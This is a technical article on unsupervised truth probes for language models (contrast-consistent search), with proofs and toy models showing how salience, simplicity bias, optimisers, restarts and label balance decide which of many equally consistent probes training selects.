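# Salience and simplicity as tie-breakers between truth probes with equal loss

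## Why the consistency loss leaves many probes tied

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates from a language model's internal state whether a statement is true. Most truth probes learn from statements that people have labeled true or false. An unsupervised truth probe learns without labels by being trained for consistency, so that if it gives "yes" a high probability as the answer to a question, it should give "no" a low one. Researchers want unsupervised probes because models sometimes output falsehoods even when their internal states contain better information, and because nobody can supply trustworthy labels for hard enough questions.

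Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs. But many different probes can be equally consistent, and some of them track features unrelated to truth. Training returns only one probe, so something other than consistency determines which. Researchers have hoped that this favors the truthful probe, either because truth is salient (it strongly affects the model's internal state) or because the truthful probe is the simplest consistent one.

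### From a question to a contrast pair

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, one list per word or word-piece at each of its layers. Such a list is an activation, and one can picture it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

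$$p(a) = \sigma(\theta \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\theta$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the output depends only on how far along that direction the activation lies.

Burns and colleagues turn a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", which form a contrast pair. The model reads each text, and the probe gets the activation at its last token (the last word-piece). The two activations differ mainly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest, and it is much harder to detect than the difference in the final word.

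Mean subtraction is the remedy. Given $n$ questions, one averages the activations of all $n$ "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same separately for the "No" texts:

$$a_i^+ = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad a_i^- = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

with $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$ the raw activations for question $i$, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ the two averages. Whatever all the "Yes" texts have in common drops out. What remains between the two halves of a pair is the contrast difference, $d_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-$. The aim, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) put it in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, is that most of this difference should come from the correctness of the claim. Nothing in the subtraction guarantees that. It removes the answer word and leaves in place every other feature that varies from question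 to question. Some versions of the method also rescale the activations, which changes nothing in what follows.

### The loss

Write $p_i^+$ for the probe's output on the "Yes" text of question $i$ and $p_i^-$ for its output on the "No" text. CCS searches for the weights and the constant that make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[\,p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\,\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\, p_i^-\}^2\Big)$$

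The first term, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text satisfies this term but gives no information. The second term, the confidence term, rules out that probe because this term is small only when at least one of the two outputs is near zero. The confidence term is not enough on its own either, since a probe that outputs 0 for every text satisfies it.

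Suppose a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.3. The two add up to 1.2, so the consistency term is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The confidence term is 0.3 squared, or 0.09, and the question contributes 0.13 in all. To get an answer, one averages the two readings of how likely "yes" is:

$$\tilde p_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_i^+ + (1 - p_i^-)\big)$$

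The answer is "yes" if this value exceeds 0.5. For the cats it is 0.8. The loss does not determine which end of the probe's direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues score both readings against the test labels and report the better score.

### Two theorems

Burns and colleagues motivated the loss with the idea that truth satisfies consistency properties "that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-no feature of the questions satisfies these properties, as measured by this loss.

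**Theorem 1.** Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. The probe with $p_i^+ = h(q_i)$ and $p_i^- = 1 - h(q_i)$ has the lowest possible loss, and its answers are exactly $h$.

The proof substitutes $h$ and $1-h$ for the probe's two outputs. The consistency term becomes $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term becomes $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2$, which is also 0 because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0. The averaged prediction is $\tfrac12(h + h) = h$.

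Four questions are enough to show a tie. In the table below, probe A tracks the correct answers, and probe B tracks whether the question is about an animal. Each cell gives the probe's output on the "Yes" text and then on the "No" text.

| Question | Correct answer | Probe A | About an animal? | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1, 0 | yes | 1, 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | 0, 1 | no | 0, 1 |
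| Is grass green? | yes | 1, 0 | no | 0, 1 |
| Are sharks mammals? | no | 0, 1 | yes | 1, 0 |

Both probes have a loss of exactly 0, because in every row each probe's two outputs add up to one and the smaller is zero. Probe A gets all four questions right. Probe B wrongly classifies grass as not green and sharks as mammals, so it gets two right, the number expected from guessing.

Theorem 1 covers only perfect probes, and no real probe is perfect, because the sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1. Theorem 2 shows that, when probes are unrestricted, the probe for truth has no advantage in loss among imperfect probes either.

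**Theorem 2.** For any probe $p$ and any labelling $g$ of the questions, there is a probe that has the same loss as $p$ and whose answers are $g$.

To build it, go through the questions one at a time. Where the answer from $p$ already agrees with $g$, keep both outputs. Where it disagrees, replace each output by one minus itself. On those questions the consistency term goes from $(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2$ to $(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2$, which is the same number, and the averaged prediction goes from $\tilde p$ to $1 - \tilde p$, which reverses the answer. (A prediction of exactly 0.5 would not reverse, a case of no practical weight.)

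The original confidence term is small only when an output is near 0, and an output near 1 does not lower it. Replacing each output with one minus itself can therefore change the term. For the cats, outputs of 0.9 and 0.3 give a term of 0.09, while the swapped outputs of 0.1 and 0.7 give 0.01, so the two probes are not tied. Farquhar and colleagues regard this asymmetry as an accident of the formula. Their symmetric version squares the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. The swap only reorders these four numbers, so the term stays the same, at 0.01 for the cats. Theorem 2 holds for the symmetric loss, which Farquhar and colleagues also use in their experiments. Theorem 1 holds for both losses.

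### What a linear probe can express

The probes in these proofs can be any function, so Probe B could be a lookup table with one entry per question. CCS trains a much more limited probe, with one weight for each activation dimension. Farquhar and colleagues state that their theorems do not show that such a classifier can represent the arbitrary probes, or that training would find them. A defender of CCS could argue that perhaps few labellings correspond to a direction in activation space, and that truth is one of them.

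How reassuring this is depends on the number of questions and dimensions. The condition below does not come from the papers, but deriving it takes only a little linear algebra.

Let $u_i = \theta \cdot a_i^+$ and $v_i = \theta \cdot a_i^-$ be the projections of question $i$'s two activations onto the weights $\theta$. Mean subtraction makes the $n$ "Yes" activations sum to zero, and likewise the $n$ "No" activations, so the $u_i$ sum to zero and so do the $v_i$, for any $\theta$. Assume these are the only two linear relations among the $2n$ activations, which requires at least $2n-2$ dimensions. If we leave out one "Yes" activation and one "No" activation, the remaining $2n-2$ are linearly independent, so for any projections we choose for them, some $\theta$ produces those projections. The two zero sums then determine the projections of the two activations we left out. Some $\theta$ therefore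 produces every list of $u_i$ and $v_i$ in which both sums are zero.

Take any labelling with $k$ "yes" answers and $n-k$ "no" answers, where neither number is zero. Set $b = 0$ and choose a positive number $t$. Let $u_i = t/k$ where the label is "yes", $u_i = -t/(n-k)$ where it is "no", and $v_i = -u_i$. The $u_i$ and the $v_i$ each sum to zero, as required. The two outputs in each pair add up to one, so the consistency term is zero, and the confidence term shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. In the four-question example, which needs six dimensions, $t = 10$ gives projections of $\pm 5$, outputs of about 0.993 and 0.007, and a loss of about 0.00004 for both Probe A's and Probe B's labellings.

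Only "all yes" and "all no" are out of reach. The averaged prediction exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p_i^+ > p_i^-$, which means when $\theta \cdot d_i$ is positive. The contrast differences add up to zero, so their projections cannot all be positive, nor all negative. These two labellings are the ones that a probe reading the answer word would produce, so mean subtraction has done precisely the job Burns and colleagues gave it, and no more. It leaves $2^n - 2$ labellings that a linear probe can fit as closely as one likes. (If the correct answer to every training question happened to be "yes", truth would be one of the two casualties.)

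Some published experiments meet this condition and others don't. Burns and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset, except one where they sampled 500, and trained on 60%. A 1,000-example dataset in one prompt wording therefore gives 600 pairs, which requires 1,198 dimensions. Of their models, GPT-J has 4,096-dimensional activations according to its published configuration, which is enough, while T5-11B has 1,024, slightly too few. But their main results pool all the wordings of a dataset, about nine on average. That gives some 5,400 pairs and requires nearly 10,800 dimensions, far more than either model has. When contrast differences outnumber dimensions, there must be further linear relations among them, and each relation makes some labellings impossible for a probe to produce. Farquhar and colleagues used a single wording per dataset, which keeps the number of pairs down. Schouten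 and Bloem (2025) note more generally in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that people often train probes on fairly small datasets, so the samples can easily number fewer than the dimensions.

More data reduces the number of arbitrary labellings that a probe can fit, but it does much less to rule out the labellings that matter most. If the model already represents a feature along its own direction, a linear probe can track that feature however many questions there are. The random word that Farquhar and colleagues appended to each prompt is a feature of this kind. Ten thousand questions would rule out a scrambled list of answers, but a probe could still track the random word or the sentiment of a sentence.

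Small datasets also create another kind of tie. If some directions are orthogonal to every training activation, adding any of them to a probe's weights leaves its outputs on the training pairs unchanged. The loss therefore stays the same, even though the probe may answer new questions differently.

In practice, the CCS loss seems to leave the choice of probe open. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS with 30 seeds (sets of random starting weights) on activations from the model Llama-2-7b. Every seed gave 94% accuracy on Amazon reviews. On SNLI, a dataset of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across seeds, with the same data and loss function. Some of that spread may come from runs that stopped at a worse loss. Burns and colleagues guard against such runs by training ten times and keeping the probe with the lowest loss, but this gives no basis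 for choosing between probes with equal loss.

### What could break the tie

Probes are loss-equivalent if they reach the same loss but classify the questions differently. A tie-breaker is whatever selects one of them, such as the starting weights, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), a penalty on large weights, the choice of data or the wording of the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues name the prompt, the optimiser and the choice of model, and see no robust argument that any of these favours knowledge over its competitors. There are two candidate arguments that the truth probe is selected anyway, and both need a definition precise enough to test.

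The salience of a feature is how strongly it shows in the contrast differences of a given dataset. A natural measure is its share of their variance. For a feature that lies along the direction $w$, with $w$ of length one, that share is

$$\frac{\sum_i (w \cdot d_i)^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2}$$

Salience needs to be measured independently of which feature the probe picks. Canavan and colleagues found that most methods followed political leaning when the prompt asked for factual correctness, and hypothesised that political leaning was the more salient feature. That may well be right, but if the probe's choice is the only evidence of salience, the claim that the probe follows the most salient feature can never be false. Variance also has a weakness, which Burns and colleagues acknowledge. One can stretch a direction inside a network and compensate in later layers without changing the network's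 behaviour. A feature's share of the variance therefore depends on the dataset and on how the model happens to encode the feature, and need not track how much the model relies on it.

A simplicity prior is a preference for the least complex solution, which for a linear probe usually means the one with the smallest weights, measured by the length of $\theta$. Suppose truth moves each contrast difference by 1 in either direction along one axis, and a rival feature (a feature other than truth that a probe can follow at equal loss) moves it by 4 in either direction along a perpendicular axis. For a probe to output 0.993 and 0.007 on a pair, the pair's projections must be 10 apart. This requires weights of length 10 for a probe that follows truth, but only 2.5 for one that follows the rival. The rival is also more salient, with 16/17 of the variance, so both tie-breakers favor the wrong feature.

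Salience and simplicity need not always favor the same probe. Variance is an average over all questions, while the weights a probe needs for confident answers depend on its worst cases. If most differences along a direction are huge and a few are almost zero, the direction has high salience, but a probe along it needs enormous weights to be confident about those few. The loss itself also favors some directions when the length of the weights is fixed, and Schouten and Bloem trace a pull towards high-variance directions to the confidence term. Probes that tie exactly when weights can grow without limit are therefore ranked once something limits the weights, such as a penalty or the end of training.

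A preference for salience or simplicity favours truth only on datasets, and in models, where truth happens to produce the largest or cleanest contrast differences. Canavan and colleagues list features more salient than truth among the open challenges for unsupervised methods. Each case therefore requires checking which of the tied probes training returns, what caused it to be selected, and whether that selection favours truth.

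## How gradient descent chooses between two tied features

Two features and two weights are enough to follow this selection by hand, without a language model. The case below is an illustration worked out for the purpose, not a published result. Let $t$ be $+1$ for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and $-1$ for the rest. Let $h$, the rival, be $+1$ for questions about animals and $-1$ for the rest. The two are independent and balanced, so each of the four combinations covers a quarter of the questions. The "Yes" text of a question has the activation $x$ and the "No" text has $-x$, where

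$$x = a\,t\,e_1 + b\,h\,e_2$$

The vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the truth feature and its rival. The numerical examples use $a=1$ and $b=2$. The activations already have mean zero, so subtracting the mean doesn't change them. The probe has a weight for each direction, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and no constant term. The weights start small and random, and plain gradient descent moves them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

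### The starting weights decide the labelling

Before the sigmoid, the probe outputs $z = a\theta_1 t + b\theta_2 h$ on the "Yes" text and $-z$ on the "No" text. Since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, the two probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are. The consistency term is therefore zero in every direction, and only the confidence term can favor one direction over another. The smaller probability is $\sigma(-|z|)$, so the loss in both the original and symmetric versions is the average of $\sigma(-|z|)^2$ over the questions. It falls as $|z|$ grows.

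The probe's answer is the sign of $z$, which matches the sign of the term with the larger magnitude. The probe sorts all the questions by truth if $|a\theta_1|$ exceeds $|b\theta_2|$, and by the rival feature otherwise.

Differentiating the loss gives the update for a step of size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\cdot \text{average of } g(|z|)\,\text{sign}(z)\,x, \qquad g(m) = 2\,\sigma(-m)^2\,\sigma(m)$$

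While the weights are small, $g$ is close to $\tfrac14$ for every question, so the weights move along the average of $\text{sign}(z)\,x$. If both weights are positive and $a\theta_1$ is larger than $b\theta_2$, then $\text{sign}(z) = t$, and the average of $t\,x$ is $a\,e_1$, because $t^2$ is always 1 and $t\,h$ averages zero. The step therefore adds $\eta a/4$ to $\theta_1$ and doesn't change $\theta_2$. If $b\theta_2$ is larger, the step adds $\eta b/4$ to $\theta_2$ and doesn't change $\theta_1$. Starting weights of 0.03 and 0.01 give terms of 0.03 and 0.02, so training increases the weight on truth. Starting weights of 0.02 and 0.015 give terms of 0.02 and 0.03, so training increases the weight on the rival, even though truth starts with the larger weight.

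Later steps do not reverse this. If the probe follows truth, the two terms partly cancel on questions where $t$ and $h$ differ, so $z$ is closer to zero on those questions. Because $g$ decreases with $|z|$, they have a larger $g$ and push $\theta_2$ down harder than the questions where $t$ and $h$ agree push it up. So $\theta_2$ shrinks towards zero while $\theta_1$ keeps growing. This also holds for large weights, provided the steps are small.

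Training therefore ends on truth only if $|\theta_1|\,a > |\theta_2|\,b$ at the start. If all starting directions are equally likely, the chance of this is

$$P(\text{truth}) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{a}{b}$$

which is 29.5% for $a=1$ and $b=2$. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance, returns the rival every time, since the variance of $x$ is 4 along $e_2$ and 1 along $e_1$. (The contrast differences are $2x$, which multiplies both variances by four and leaves the rival with 80% of the total.) Gradient descent does favour the more salient feature, but it lets truth through in three runs out of ten.

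### Restarts

Burns and colleagues trained ten probes and kept the one with the lowest loss. In the toy case, this rule almost always selects the rival. Once a probe is confident, its loss is close to $1/(4a^2T)$ if it follows truth and $1/(4b^2T)$ if it follows the rival, where $T$ is the number of steps times the step size. After equally long training, a probe that follows the rival has about a quarter of the loss of one that follows truth. The rule therefore returns truth only if all ten runs start on truth's side, which has probability $0.295^{10}$, or about 5 in a million.

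| Strength of truth relative to the rival | Truth from one run | Truth from principal component analysis | Truth from the lowest-loss run of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| twice as strong | 70% | always | all but 5 in a million |
| 10% stronger | 53% | always | 99.95% |
| rival 10% stronger | 47% | never | 0.05% |
| rival twice as strong | 30% | never | 5 in a million |

Reporting the best of ten runs is meant to discard badly trained probes, but it also turns a slight bias toward the stronger feature into near certainty. At least in cases like this one, it gives nearly the same result as principal component analysis.

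The starting weights matter so much because yes-no features put the activations in separate clusters. If $t$ and $h$ were instead continuous and followed bell curves, $z$ would follow a bell curve too. The loss would depend only on its variance $a^2\theta_1^2 + b^2\theta_2^2$, and each weight would grow at a rate proportional to its feature's variance. By the time the rival's weight had grown a hundredfold, truth's would have grown about threefold. Almost every run would lean towards the rival, even without restarts.

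Real activations presumably fall between these cases. Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only the confidence term on IMDB film reviews. Over 30 seeds, the learned direction had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations (1 means the same direction, 0 a perpendicular one). This is a strong preference for that component, since two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have a similarity near zero. The starting point could still matter, and in some published experiments, some seeds learn one feature while others learn another.

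*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) gives an algebraic reason why CCS should favour salient features. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the projections of a pair's two activations onto a feature's direction. After mean subtraction, the variance of $X - Y$ equals $E(X^2) + E(Y^2) - 2E(XY)$, where $E$ is the average. The squared terms are large when the projections are large, as the confidence term requires, and $-2E(XY)$ is positive when the projections have opposite signs, as the consistency term requires. The two objectives are similar but not the same, because variance keeps rising with the size of the projections, while the CCS loss flattens out near zero. Gradient descent also finds a nearby solution, which need not be the best one.

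### What the margin theorems add

Here too the more salient feature is the simpler one to follow. For $|z|$ to be at least 4 on every question, a probe for truth needs a weight of 4 and a probe for the rival needs a weight of 2. The probe for the rival can use a smaller weight because its margin, the distance from the probe's boundary to the nearest activation, is 2, while the margin for truth is 1.

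*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when some linear classifier can sort the labelled training data perfectly, training a linear classifier by gradient descent converges to the direction with the widest margin, even with no penalty on the weights. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that this matters when there are more dimensions than examples, because infinitely many directions then label the training data correctly but only some of them do well on new data.

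The theorem takes the labels as given. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the direction it predicts does not depend on the starting weights, as long as the step size is small enough. CCS is given no labels, and in the toy case the starting weights determine them. Once every $z$ has settled on a sign, the loss behaves like an ordinary classification loss with those signs as labels, and the theorem applies from there. Of two probes that both sort by truth, with weights (3, 1) and (3, 0), it predicts the direction of the second. It does not cover the choice between a probe for truth and a probe for the rival, so it does not imply that gradient descent on the CCS loss finds the widest margin overall, which here would mean the rival.

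Burns and colleagues trained CCS with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW is a variant of Adam that also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as those with large ones. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam also converges to a widest margin on labelled, separable data, but with the size of the weights measured by the largest single weight rather than their overall length.

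This change can reverse the outcome. Suppose truth, still with strength 1, is spread evenly over 16 entries of the activation, 0.25 in each, while the rival has all its strength of 2 in one other entry. To reach $z = 4$, the probe for truth needs 16 weights of 1, and the probe for the rival needs one weight of 2. The rival is simpler if we measure the probe's length (2 against 4), but truth is simpler if we measure its largest weight (1 against 2). Early in training, Adam also raises $z$ twice as fast along truth, so the runs that follow truth now have the lower loss. If the starting weights still send 30% of runs to truth, the best of ten follows truth about 97% of the time, up from 5 in a million. The features and their variances are the same as before. Only the optimiser and how the model happens to spread each feature over its activation entries have changed, and neither has any evident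 connection with truth.

Even this theorem fits CCS only loosely, because Zhang and colleagues assume a learning rate that decays to zero, whereas Burns and colleagues report a single rate of 0.01. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) covers constant rates. For a model with one layer of weights, such as a linear probe, its result still gives the largest-weight margin if the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries. That condition is doubtful in the toy case, where the gradient for the losing feature shrinks toward zero. For networks of more than two layers at a constant rate, Gronich and Vardi prove that the final direction can depend on the starting weights even when the labels are fixed, so a deeper probe would add another source of arbitrariness.

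Batching also affects which solution Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the ordinary length-based margin if it sees one example at a time. Adam's formula contains a tiny constant, $10^{-8}$ by default, that prevents division by zero. Zhang and colleagues leave it out, but note earlier work in which Adam with the constant eventually behaves like plain gradient descent.

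All these results describe the limit of very long training. Soudry and colleagues call the convergence very slow, and the 2018 paper gives the rate as one over the logarithm of the number of steps. But CCS training lasts only 1,000 passes through the data. AdamW's weight decay also has little time to act as a simplicity prior. With a weight decay setting of 0.01, a common default, and one step per pass, it would shrink an otherwise unchanging weight by about 10% over the run.

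The most important difference may be that pairs in the toy case are exact mirror images and real pairs are not. Both activations of a real pair also contain whatever the two texts have in common, and the consistency term penalises directions in which that common part varies. With the consistency term alone, Schouten and Bloem's probes had almost no component along the top principal components. If the model encodes truth in a more nearly mirrored way than a rival feature, the consistency term will favour truth, which would be a reason for optimism that the argument from salience doesn't provide.

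### Simplicity bias in networks

Researchers have long observed that neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, and often stop there, a tendency they call simplicity bias. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, describe the mechanism in small linear networks. Gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, and the time each takes is inversely proportional to its strength. A simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser that equalises the update across directions, learns all features at the same speed.

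They then trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, each with a bright pixel whose position also gave away the digit. On test images where the digit and the pixel disagreed, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. Making the pixel brighter removed the advantage of gradient descent. The pixel's brightness plays the same role as $b$ in the toy case. (For a linear probe, Muon would make little difference. The weights form a single row, so equalising the update only rescales it and leaves its direction alone.)

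Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, 2026) find the same ordering in a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models. Early in learning a feature, the relevant weight grows at a rate proportional to the square of the feature's strength, so doubling the strength makes the weight grow four times as fast. To counter this, they repeat or augment the training examples that the model learns late. This improved the accuracy of several small language models on mathematical reasoning tasks by up to 18% in relative terms.

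A network can ignore the weaker feature completely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Shah and colleagues (2020) joined an image of a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart. The networks used only the digit, and replacing the photographs didn't change their answers. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles (several networks trained separately and combined) did not prevent this. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes a related theorem, in which the strength of one feature reduces the network's response to another, much as the leading weight in the toy case drives the other towards zero.

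Simplicity bias is well documented, but nothing in the mechanism favours the feature that people care about. In these experiments the simple feature was a digit or a bright pixel, so a defender of CCS cannot count on the bias to select truth.

In supervised training, more data can correct a preference for the simpler feature. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a network minimizes the total length of a description of its rule and the errors the rule leaves. With little data, a simple but unreliable shortcut gives the shortest total. As data accumulate, the shortcut's errors add up, and at some point the complex, reliable feature gives a shorter one. The paper's experiments on partly synthetic data followed this pattern. CCS uses no labels, so the rival feature can't make label errors, and more data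 never counts against it.

### Truth is less salient when most answers are "yes"

The balance of answers changes how salient truth is, without any change to the model. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". The average of $t$ is then $2\pi - 1$, which mean subtraction removes, and the variance of truth's part of the activation becomes

$$a^2\big(1 - (2\pi-1)^2\big) = 4\pi(1-\pi)\,a^2$$

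That is $a^2$ when the answers are balanced, $0.36a^2$ when 90% are "yes" and $0.04a^2$ when 99% are.

The required weight rises much faster. After mean subtraction with 90% "yes", truth moves the activation by only $0.2a$ on the "yes" questions and by $-1.8a$ on the "no" questions. To be confident on the "yes" questions, a probe needs a weight five times as large as before. Adding a constant to $z$ doesn't help, because the same constant applies to both texts of a pair, so their probabilities would no longer add up to one. In the toy case, a run now ends on truth only if the smaller of truth's two displacements outweighs the rival from the start.

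| Share of "yes" answers | Variance of truth | Weight needed for $\lvert z\rvert \ge 4$ on every question | Truth from one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 30% |
| 90% | 0.36 | 20 | 6% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 200 | 0.6% |

The rival's variance stays at 4 and its weight at 2. At 90%, truth has lost about two thirds of its salience, but judged by the weight it needs, its squared strength looks 25 times weaker. The two tie-breakers therefore no longer give the same measure of how far truth is behind the rival.

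Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, which makes truth as salient as possible. Balancing requires knowing the answers, which are unavailable when an unsupervised probe would be useful. The same formula can also be used to reduce the rival's salience. If every question is about an animal, $h$ never varies, so mean subtraction removes it and truth has no competitor. This helps only with rivals that someone has thought of.

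### Salience has to be measured before training

In the toy case, two seeds on identical activations can produce one probe for truth and one for the rival. If we infer salience only from the finished probe, truth is both more and less salient than the rival in the same dataset. If we instead measure salience before training, as share of variance, the rival has 80% in both runs, and the claim that the most salient feature always prevails is false in about three runs out of ten.

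Simplicity invites the same mistake, and it leaves more freedom to make it because it can be measured in more ways. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the notions of simplicity used in the literature are not equivalent. Even for a linear probe, overall length and largest weight can rank the same two features in opposite orders, so anyone who chooses the measure afterwards can call either one simpler. *Position* (2026) questions whether the bias is towards simplicity at all, since what looks like a bias towards simple patterns may be a bias towards patterns that occur often in the training data. The class-balance formula gives a small example, in which rare "no" answers make truth harder for the probe to follow, although truth is no more complicated.

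Measuring the variance of a known feature requires labels for it. Schouten and Bloem offer a partial substitute for features nobody has thought of. They rank directions by how much the variance changes when one adds or subtracts the two activations in each pair. A single direction far ahead of the rest suggests that the dataset isolates one feature. On Amazon reviews, where CCS was reliable, one direction stood out. Where no direction stood out as much, CCS results varied more between seeds.

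On COPA, a dataset that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two directions stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme values along the top direction and found that it separated unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones. The second direction was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of their 30 CCS seeds. They needed labels to establish that the second direction was the one that tracked truth.

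## The first evidence: truth found by principal component analysis

The idea that training favours truth began as an observation by Burns and colleagues, whose 2022 paper has the heading "Truth is a salient feature". They wanted to rule out the possibility that the direction CCS learns is hard to find and takes a lot of data, and they had two results against it. CCS sometimes worked after training on a single contrast pair, and two simple clustering methods that ignore the consistency loss did nearly as well.

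Like CCS, the clustering methods project a question's contrast difference onto a direction and answer by the sign of the result. They differ from CCS only in how they choose the direction, so comparing the methods amounts to comparing tie-breakers.

### Two ways to cluster the differences

The first clustering method projects the contrast differences $d_i$ onto their top principal component, the unit vector $w$ that maximizes $\sum_i (w \cdot d_i)^2$. Questions with a positive projection form one cluster and the rest form the other. The method has no random start, so the same data always give the same clusters. As with CCS, the test labels determine which cluster means "yes".

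The second method answers the objection that one can stretch a direction inside a network without changing the network's behaviour. It looks for a direction along which the projections form two humps, whatever their scale, by minimising

$$L(w) = \frac{\operatorname{var}\{w\cdot d_i : w\cdot d_i < 0\} + \operatorname{var}\{w\cdot d_i : w\cdot d_i \ge 0\}}{\operatorname{var}\{w\cdot d_i\}}$$

Projections of −5, −4, 4 and 5 have a variance of 0.25 on each side of zero and 20.5 overall. The ratio is the sum of the two side variances divided by the overall variance, which is about 0.02 here. Multiplying all four projections by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. For a single bell curve centred on zero, the ratio is about 0.73. Burns and colleagues start from a random direction and lower the ratio with Adam for 20 passes, while resetting the direction to length one. They repeat this from 20 starts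 and keep the direction with the lowest ratio.

In the two-feature model of the previous section, this search doesn't break the tie. Every difference lies at exactly $\pm 2a$ along truth and $\pm 2b$ along the rival, so both directions have a ratio of zero and the result depends on the random start. If we add equal noise along both directions, the stronger feature has the lower ratio, so the search again selects it.

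### The scores

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets with balanced labels, covering sentiment, topic, inference between sentences, story completion, question answering and common sense. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Own answers" are the model's outputs, calibrated by shifting the threshold until half fall on each side. The supervised probe is trained on labels and serves as a ceiling.

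| Model | Own answers | CCS | Top component | Two-humped search | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 79.0 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 83.7 |

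The two clustering methods score within about one point of CCS and three points above the models' own answers, but more than 13 points below the supervised probe. So the activations contain a good deal of information about the correct answer that the most salient direction does not capture.

T0, a version of T5 trained on many language tasks, is the clearest example. A supervised probe on its activations gave the correct answer 90.5% of the time, while the top principal component did so 65.3% of the time. Burns and colleagues leave T0 out of the mean because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, which inflates its own score, but its results are still informative about salience.

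The means also hide large differences between datasets. When Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on Llama-2-7b, reading the activation at the answer word, it averaged 93% accuracy on Amazon reviews and 54% on RTE, which asks whether one text implies another. Burns and colleagues had used both datasets. An average of 70% could therefore mean that truth is the leading direction on some datasets and far from it on others.

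### Training on one pair

To test CCS with little data, Burns and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 4 and more contrast pairs, drew 32 samples of each size and tested the probes on every wording of the dataset. CCS often did well with few pairs, sometimes with only one, though results varied a lot between datasets. The averages for mean subtraction must come from more than one question, because subtracting averages taken from a single pair would leave only zeros. Burns and colleagues trained the probes on the wording for which the model's own answers were most accurate, and finding that wording takes labels.

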